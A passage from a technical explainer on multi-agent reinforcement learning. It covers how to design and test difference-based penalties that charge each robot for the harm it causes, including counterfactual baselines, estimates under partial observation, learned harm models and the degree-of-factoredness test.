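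The −10 arrives after the move that caused it, so the agent needs a learning method that takes later rewards into account, such as the Q-learning that Tumer and Agogino used. Their calculation deletes an agent and keeps the others' recorded moves, as the second shortcut does. This matters less on their grid than it would for robots that avoid each other, because each agent on the grid chose its moves from its own position alone and couldn't step aside for another.

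They also tried average actions as the baseline. With four moves and ten steps, there are more than a million possible sequences, so they averaged over one move at a time, starting from where the agent actually was. The subtracted term therefore depends on the agent's earlier moves, so the signal is no longer exactly factored over the episode.

The tests used 40 and 100 agents on a grid with the best tokens in one corner. Agents that learned from their own tokens did worse than agents moving at random, because they all headed for that corner. Agents that learned from the team's total did slightly better. Removing the agent gave very good results, and replacing its move with an average move gave almost the best possible results. Averaging the *outcomes* of the possible moves did no better than removing the agent.

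Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, found a way to take account of knock-on effects without running the system again. It is exact when the dynamics are linear, which means that each agent's starting action makes its own separate contribution to the final state. The final state without an agent is then

actual final state − (agent's starting action × its effect per unit on each part of the system).

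For example, suppose a robot leaks two litres of water, and one litre ends up in each of two rooms. If the rooms finally contain four and three litres, they would have contained three and two without the robot. The harm itself doesn't have to be linear in the amount of water. If it is the sum of the squared amounts, the robot's charge is (16 + 9) − (9 + 4) = 12.

Nonlinear dynamics need more terms. If the effects depend on pairs of agents, Wolpert and Lawson treat each pair as an extra variable, so for 50 agents they subtract 50 terms instead of one. Arbitrary interactions among 50 agents with two states each would need 2^50 variables, more than a quadrillion. For smooth dynamics, they instead use the slope of the final state with respect to the agent's action. This approximation is good when the agent makes a small difference, but a person's decision to turn round is a jump, and the slope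 gives little information about it.

In simulations with 50 agents, signals of this kind beat the shared reward under both linear and quadratic dynamics. In a test of the slope method, agents with the shared reward chose no better than chance. When agents could observe only 75% of the final state, a signal that ignored the unseen part was only about 90% factored, but it still did better than the fully factored version. The fully factored version was noisier because it counted the unseen part in the total but couldn't subtract it. A small error in D can therefore be worth accepting if it removes a lot of noise. The errors in the spill and detour examples are large, because they remove most or all of the charge.

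### Charging for influence on later agents

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) tracks indirect influence more precisely, using a separate reward for each agent and a graph of which agents can affect which others at each step. The signal for an agent's action includes another agent's rewards only from the first moment the action could have affected that agent, directly or through others. If a robot moves on the ground floor, its signal leaves out any delay upstairs that occurs before the move could have had an effect there. Le and Ta prove that leaving out these earlier rewards doesn't change the average gradient, so the signal is gradient-correct.

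The method's upper limit on the number of training samples falls more when influence spreads slowly. It falls by a factor equal to the number of agents if the agents never affect each other, and hardly at all if everyone affects everyone immediately. With 50 agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and influence that takes 100 steps to reach each other agent, the limit falls by a factor of about 2.6. The method also needs harm that splits into separate parts, such as each person's delay. If the graph misses a link, the agent's penalty leaves out the harm that passes through that link, as in the detour example.

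Deshmukh and colleagues extended the average-action baseline to teams whose members act in a fixed order. For each agent, D is the team's expected reward just before that agent acts, averaged over the agent's possible actions and how later agents would respond to each. D may depend on everything that happened earlier, because the agent's action can't change it. If the robot approaches the person half the time, the expected harm is 2.5. The robot's charge is then 2.5 for approaching and −2.5 for keeping away, which gives the correct gap of 5.

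They split this credit into a direct effect and an indirect effect through later agents. In the detour example, the whole charge is indirect. To estimate it, they sample how later agents would respond and predict the reward with a fitted model, so they don't have to evaluate the team again. Their upper bound on the noise in the indirect part grows with the number of later agents, but the bound for the direct part doesn't. Large effect sets cause a similar problem.

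The method also worked with teams of language models. On science questions, its training regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) was 17% lower than the best comparable method's. On Python tasks, it was 61% lower than with a shared reward. These tests measured task success, not harm. A trainer can also check as often as necessary how a language model would have answered a different message, which isn't possible with a person in a corridor.

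*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses a simpler rule with no counterfactual. Each agent keeps part of the credit for what follows its turn and passes the rest back to the agent before it. If three agents each pass back half of a final reward of 1, the last keeps 0.5, the second 0.25 and the first 0.125, and the remaining 0.125 is discarded. This gives early agents a stake in later success, but it would be a crude way to penalize harm, because an agent would be penalized for damage just for acting before the agent that caused it.

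*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the part of an action's effect that passes through later agents' actions from the part that passes through changes in the environment. The detour would fall under the first and the puddle under the second, so an auditor could tell whether to look at how people react to the robots or at the state of the floor.

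*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues that some credit questions about an orchestrator, an agent that directs others, can't be answered from the record of what happened because they require a comparison with a run that never took place. A designer needs that comparison to measure how much difference the orchestrator made, but not to give it the right incentive, because an effect-set penalty uses only the actual record and is still factored. However, an orchestrator influences almost everything its team does, so its effect set would cover nearly the whole record and its penalty would be about as noisy as the shared one.

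## Estimate and test the penalty with limited information

A difference penalty subtracts the harm in a situation that never happened. A designer who has a formula for H and knows every robot's route can calculate the penalty in one line of arithmetic. In a real warehouse, the designer may have neither the formula nor the routes. The harm might be an outside measurement, such as the number of complaints that day, and each robot might know where only a few of the others are.

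The designer can leave out the unseen robots, estimate what they are doing, or learn a model of harm from past data. Each option introduces errors, and how much an error matters depends mainly on whether it enters both terms of the penalty or only the subtracted one.

### Robots that see only some of the others

*Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, by Tumer and Agogino, defines four versions of the difference utility for agents that can't see all the others. Two of them assume that a central system broadcasts the actual total to every agent, so the agent only has to approximate the subtracted term. The other two calculate both terms from what the agent can see. In each pair, one version ignores the hidden agents ("truncated") and the other estimates them.

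The table applies all four to the corridor with squared harm. Ten robots each enter half the time, and robot i can see three of the other nine. The number of those three in the corridor is v, and the number of all nine in the corridor is m. On average, three of the six unseen robots are in the corridor, so robot i's best estimate of m is v + 3. The corridor is worth 8. The "agreement" column gives the share of situations in which robot i's signal and the full objective, G, move in the same direction when robot i switches routes.

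| Penalty | Charge in the corridor | Charge on the detour | Agreement with G | Learnability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | (m + 1)² | m² | 100% | 0.65 |
| Exact difference | 2m + 1 | 0 | 100% | 4.71 |
| Broadcast total, unseen robots ignored | (m + 1)² − v² | m² − v² | 100% | 0.71 |
| Broadcast total, unseen robots estimated | (m + 1)² − (v + 3)² | m² − (v + 3)² | 100% | 0.79 |
| Both terms ignore unseen robots | 2v + 1 | 0 | 25% | 3.27 |
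| Both terms estimate unseen robots | 2v + 7 | 0 | 79% | 8.16 |

With a broadcast total, an error in the subtracted term is the same whichever route robot i takes, so the penalty stays factored. The error only adds noise, but it can add a lot. Tumer's experiments used a cruder estimate, which scales up the number of agents seen. Here, robot i sees a third of the others, so it would estimate m as 3v. Learnability then drops to 0.49, which is worse than subtracting nothing.

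When both terms use the same guess, most of the noise cancels, but an error in the size of robot i's effect remains, and more training can't remove it. If each robot ignores everyone it can't see, its penalty is at most 7 for entering a corridor worth 8, so all ten robots enter and G is −20. Estimating the unseen robots is much better and agrees with G in 79% of these situations. However, a robot that saw nobody and got a fixed penalty of 10 would agree in 75% of them, because the corridor is usually too full already.

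Ignoring unseen robots is safe if they don't affect how much harm robot i adds, which is always true when harm is additive. *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning* (2023) argues similarly for local observation, on the grounds that in many multi-agent tasks the interactions are mostly local and the total reward splits into local rewards. Ignoring unseen robots is least safe near a threshold. If it takes three robots to block a corridor and robot i sees only one of the two already inside, its penalty for blocking the corridor is zero, even though its entry completes the blockage.

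The broadcast versions also require that robot i's estimate not depend on its own behaviour, but a robot's behaviour often determines what it sees. Suppose four other robots are in the corridor, and robot i can see them only from inside. If it enters, the harm is 25 and it subtracts 16, so its penalty is 9. If it takes the detour, the harm is 16 and it subtracts nothing, so its penalty is 16. Entering therefore raises the harm by 9 but lowers robot i's penalty by 7. A fixed camera in the corridor would solve this, because robot i would then subtract 16 on either route.

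Tumer compared the four versions in a congestion game with 100 agents, where each resource worked best with five users. Each trial lasted 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 25 runs. When agents could see fewer than about 10% of the others, the broadcast versions did best, because they were close to the plain shared reward. At most other levels, the version that estimated the hidden agents in both terms did best, getting up to 75% closer to the optimum than the other versions with the same information.

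Agents that received the broadcast total and ignored hidden agents did worse when they could see half the others than when they could see 5%. The subtracted term was too small to matter at 5%, but at 50% it was large and still far from the right value, so it added noise.

The version that ignored hidden agents in both terms had a clear signal but did worst overall. When agents could see 70% of the others, they improved at first and then got steadily worse, because they were learning the wrong behavior from that signal.

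### Learning a model of the harm

If the designer has no formula for H, a model has to supply the harm for routes nobody took. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, did this with a method called Dr.Reinforce. When the reward function is known, the method applies the average-action baseline directly to the reward at each step. When it isn't, a central neural network learns to predict the reward from the state and everyone's actions. Each agent's signal is then

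the reward the team received − the network's average prediction over the agent's possible actions.

This requires one prediction per possible action for each agent at each step. The designer uses the network only during training, so the agents can later act on local information alone.

The first term is the real reward, as in Tumer's broadcast versions. In a one-step task such as the corridor, network errors therefore add noise to the gradient but don't bias it.

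Foerster and colleagues' earlier method takes both terms from a network that predicts the total of all future rewards. Predicting the current reward is ordinary regression, but the total is harder to learn because the network partly trains on its own predictions and the right answer changes whenever the agents change their behaviour.

Castellini and colleagues tested teams of three, five and eight agents on a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs for each setting. In one task, agents spread out over landmarks and lost reward for collisions. With three agents, the learned reward worked as well as the true one. With larger teams it fell behind, but still beat the other methods that lacked the true reward. The network's errors on randomly chosen states and actions also grew with team size. In the second task, chasing a moving prey, the errors stayed low and the learned reward worked nearly as well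 as the true one at every team size.

Errors on unfamiliar actions especially affect a penalty, because the subtracted term depends on an action the agent didn't take. If every robot has always used the corridor, the data don't show what happens when it is empty. Castellini and colleagues also suspect that the agents sometimes settled into poor behavior before the network became accurate and couldn't unlearn it afterwards. A designer can reduce both risks by training the harm model on deliberately varied routes before the robots start to learn from it.

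They also added artificial errors to the rewards in the subtracted term. Symmetric errors largely cancelled out, but deleting some of the values did more damage. For harm, deleted values would correspond to unreported incidents. Suppose a third of all harm goes unrecorded. The fifth robot to enter the corridor adds 9 to the harm, but only 6 appears in the records and in the estimates of any model trained on them. If the corridor is worth 8, the robot enters, although the harm it adds is greater than the benefit.

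A designer who knows something about the structure of the harm can use a simpler model. Deshmukh and colleagues rely on such knowledge in their additive model, but note that including interactions can make the number of terms grow combinatorially, and that free-form outputs must first be sorted into task-specific categories. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a separate counterfactual credit for each objective and combines them only when it updates an agent. If harm were one of the objectives, a designer could check the harm estimates separately from task rewards.

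### Agents that model only themselves

The method in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) needs even less information. Each agent learns to predict the system's total from its own state and action. It then takes the broadcast total and subtracts the total it predicts for a fixed default state and action.

In a bar problem with 1,000 agents, this estimate eventually matched the exact difference reward and did almost ten times as well as the shared reward. In a simulation of exploring rovers, it reached 88% of the exact version's performance with ten agents and beat the shared reward by 23%. With a hundred agents, it reached 79% of the exact version's performance and beat the shared reward by 49%.

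Colby and colleagues also checked a million random states and found that the agents' predictions moved in the same direction as the true total in 94% of states with ten agents and 78% with a hundred. They suggest that this agreement is linked to performance, although two data points are weak evidence. They tested the agents' models, not the signal the agents learned from. That signal subtracts the prediction for one default case, which stays the same whatever the other agents are doing at that moment. By the learnability ratio, the signal is therefore no clearer than the shared reward. Its advantage probably comes from something else, such as cancelling slow changes in the total as the other agents learn.

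Agents can also pass information to each other. In *Surrogate Difference Evaluations with Limited Peer to Peer Communications*, King, Forer and colleagues (2018) report 95% of full performance with 0.04% of the communication.

### Models that look only one step ahead

Dr.Reinforce has a problem in longer tasks that a better network wouldn't fix. At every step, it subtracts the average reward over the actions the agent could take in the current state, but the agent's earlier actions helped create that state. Castellini and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, but their proof treats the later subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action, which they generally aren't.

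In the ten-step puddle example, a robot that spills water in the first step and can't mop it up gets a penalty of 1 instead of 10, the same error as with the step-by-step baseline.

Li, Xie and Lu (2022) studied this bias in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* and found a way to control it. They multiply the average subtracted at the current step by β, the next step's average by β², and so on, where β is between 0 and 1. For the puddle, the charge for spilling is 1 when β is 1, about 5.0 when β is 0.9 and 9.5 when β is 0.5. They report good results in StarCraft from balancing the bias against clearer credit. Subtracting only the current step's average removes the bias completely but leaves in all the noise from later steps.

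*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related error in methods that learn a separate reward for each agent. Even if an agent's reward is right for the current step, the agent's action can change the situations other agents later face, and so change their rewards. A designer therefore has to choose between a model of immediate harm, which misses these delayed effects, and a model of all future harm, which is harder to learn.

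### Testing a penalty before training

A penalty built from estimates is rarely exactly factored, so the designer needs to know how often it goes wrong. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, defined the *degree of factoredness* for this purpose. Let z be a situation and z′ the same situation with only agent i's behaviour changed. For a penalty, the measure is

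the share of alternatives z′ for which [p_i(z) − p_i(z′)] × [H(z) − H(z′)] > 0.

The product is positive when the penalty and the harm move in the same direction. A designer with a simulator can measure this before any training:

1. Run the robots and record the situations they get into.
2. In each situation, change one robot's behaviour, keep the other robots' policies the same, and run the simulation to the end of the task.
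3. Record the change in the robot's total penalty, in total harm and in G.
4. Go back to the same situation and change the other robots' behaviour instead, to calculate the learnability ratio.
5. Average both measures over similar situations and plot them on a map, for example by how crowded the corridor is and how many people are nearby.

A penalty with a step-by-step baseline would pass a one-step test, so it matters that the test runs to the end of the task. Plotting a map can reveal a small region where the penalty always points the wrong way, which an average can hide.

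If neither the penalty nor the harm changes, the product is zero, and the formula counts this as disagreement. Agogino and Tumer kept this flaw in their 2008 version. Such cases are rare when harm varies smoothly but common when it has a threshold. In the earlier all-or-nothing example with ten robots, one robot's route changes the harm only 7% of the time, so the exact difference penalty and the shared penalty would both have a degree of factoredness of 0.07, although Agogino and Tumer write that a reward equal to the system's total always has a degree of 1.

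The next table shows six situations in a corridor with five robots, where the harm is 10 if three or more are inside. Robot i can see three of the other four. Each entry is the change when robot i switches from the detour to the corridor.

| Seen robots inside | Unseen robots inside | Total harm | Exact difference penalty | Penalty that ignores the unseen robot | Flat penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
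| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting ties as agreement seems the obvious correction, but it isn't enough. Here are the scores under both rules, together with two separate rates.

| Penalty | Ties count as disagreement | Ties count as agreement | Harmful moves charged | Harmless moves charged |
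| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact difference | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Ignores the unseen robot | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Flat charge of 1 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| No penalty at all | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The flat charge scores as well as the exact penalty under the original rule, and under the corrected rule, having no penalty scores as well as the penalty that ignores the unseen robot. The last two columns distinguish all four, so a designer should report those rates separately. If the harm values come from a noisy simulator, the designer must also decide how small a change counts as zero.

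The test should then include the task. If the corridor is worth 8, entering lowers G by 2 in the third and fourth situations and raises it by 8 in the others. The flat charge flagged both harmful moves before, but now it deters neither. The test should also measure how much each wrong choice loses. A robot that ignores the unseen robot makes two wrong choices and loses 10 in total, 2 by entering in the fourth situation and 8 by staying out in the fifth. A robot with no penalty also makes two wrong choices but loses only 4 in total.

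When few moves affect the harm, the test needs many samples. If only 7% of moves do, finding 100 of them takes about 1,400 samples. The designer can save time by sampling more heavily near the threshold.

The choice of test situations can also make the results misleading. Agogino and Tumer recorded states from agents that acted at random. They warned that states recorded during learning could give different results, although preliminary checks showed little difference in their simulation. The difference would be large once five robots have settled in a corridor that three can block. Moving any one of them leaves the corridor blocked, so every result is a tie and a penalty that is always zero passes the test perfectly. The designer should therefore sample from several stages of training and sometimes move two or three robots together.

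### Thirty rovers

Agogino and Tumer ran their test in a simulation where 30 rovers explored a plane of 100 by 115 units. The value of observing a point of interest fell with the square of the distance, and only the closest rover's observation of each point counted. Each rover had eight sensor readings, four for nearby points and four for nearby rovers, and a small neural network turned these into movements. The researchers added 10% noise to every movement, and each episode lasted 15 steps.

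In the fixed environment, 15 points worth 3 each lay to the left of the rovers' starting position, and one point worth 10 lay to the right. In the changing environment, 100 points of equal value moved to new random positions for every episode, so the rovers had to learn a general rule instead of a route.

The study compared four rewards:

- the team's whole score
- an own-effect reward, calculated as if the rover were alone
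- the exact difference reward
- a difference reward that counted only the other rovers within a limited range

The last of these used about 3% of the information on other rovers' positions, or about as much as knowing where one of the other 29 is.

Agogino and Tumer mapped each state by how close a rover was to points of interest and to other rovers. In part of the map for the fixed environment, the own-effect reward disagreed with the team's score more often than a random reward would have. The limited difference reward was much better aligned with the team's score than the own-effect reward, and it was easier to learn from than the exact difference reward. The team score was hard to learn from except close to the points of interest.

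The training results broadly matched the maps. Rovers with the own-effect reward got worse as they trained. The limited difference reward performed better than the exact one in the fixed environment, despite using little information, but worse in the changing environment. Agogino and Tumer needed 50 trials to sample the rewards' properties, but 6,000 to train the rovers.

The result in the fixed environment shows that giving up some factoredness can improve learning. The limited reward sometimes favored actions that made the overall result worse, but it showed each rover its own effect more clearly, so the rover made better use of a limited number of trials. The exact reward's advantage in the changing environment is harder to explain from the maps alone. One likely reason is that rovers on a fixed layout repeatedly meet the same few situations, so errors in other situations matter little,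 while rovers in a changing environment need a general rule that works everywhere.

Longer training reduces the effect of noise, because the agent averages over more tries, but it doesn't correct misalignment, which makes the average itself wrong. Suppose robot i assumes there are 1.5 unseen robots in the corridor when there are 3. Its average charge falls from 10 to 7, so it learns to enter a corridor worth 8, and with less noise it learns this mistake sooner. An approximate penalty is therefore reasonable when training is short and the errors are small compared with the gap between the agent's options. It is a bad choice when the errors fall in the most harmful situations, even if those errors are few.

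Training could start with the clear approximate penalty and switch to the exact one later, although the rover study didn't test this. The exact penalty's noise is worst early in training, and the approximation's errors matter most once the robots' behavior has settled.

### When something goes wrong

Some problems appear only in training. The table lists common signs, their likely causes and a check for each.

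| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm falls when robots learn from the penalty alone, but not when they also have tasks | The penalty moves in the same direction as harm but by too little, or its weight is too low | Compare the size of the change in the penalty with the change in harm |
| Penalties are all near zero while harm is high | More robots than necessary cause the harm, the penalty ignores unseen robots, or the subtracted record keeps other people's reactions | Move several robots together, then rerun the simulation without one robot |
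| Learning stalls as the designer adds robots | The penalty includes too much noise from other robots, or a poor estimate of the hidden ones adds more | Measure learnability at two fleet sizes |
| Robots repeatedly cause harm and undo it | The baseline restarts at each step, or the simulated future is too short | Add up the charges over a whole task and compare them with the total harm |
| Results improve at first, then get worse | The penalty is easy to learn but not factored with respect to G | Repeat the test on situations from late in training |
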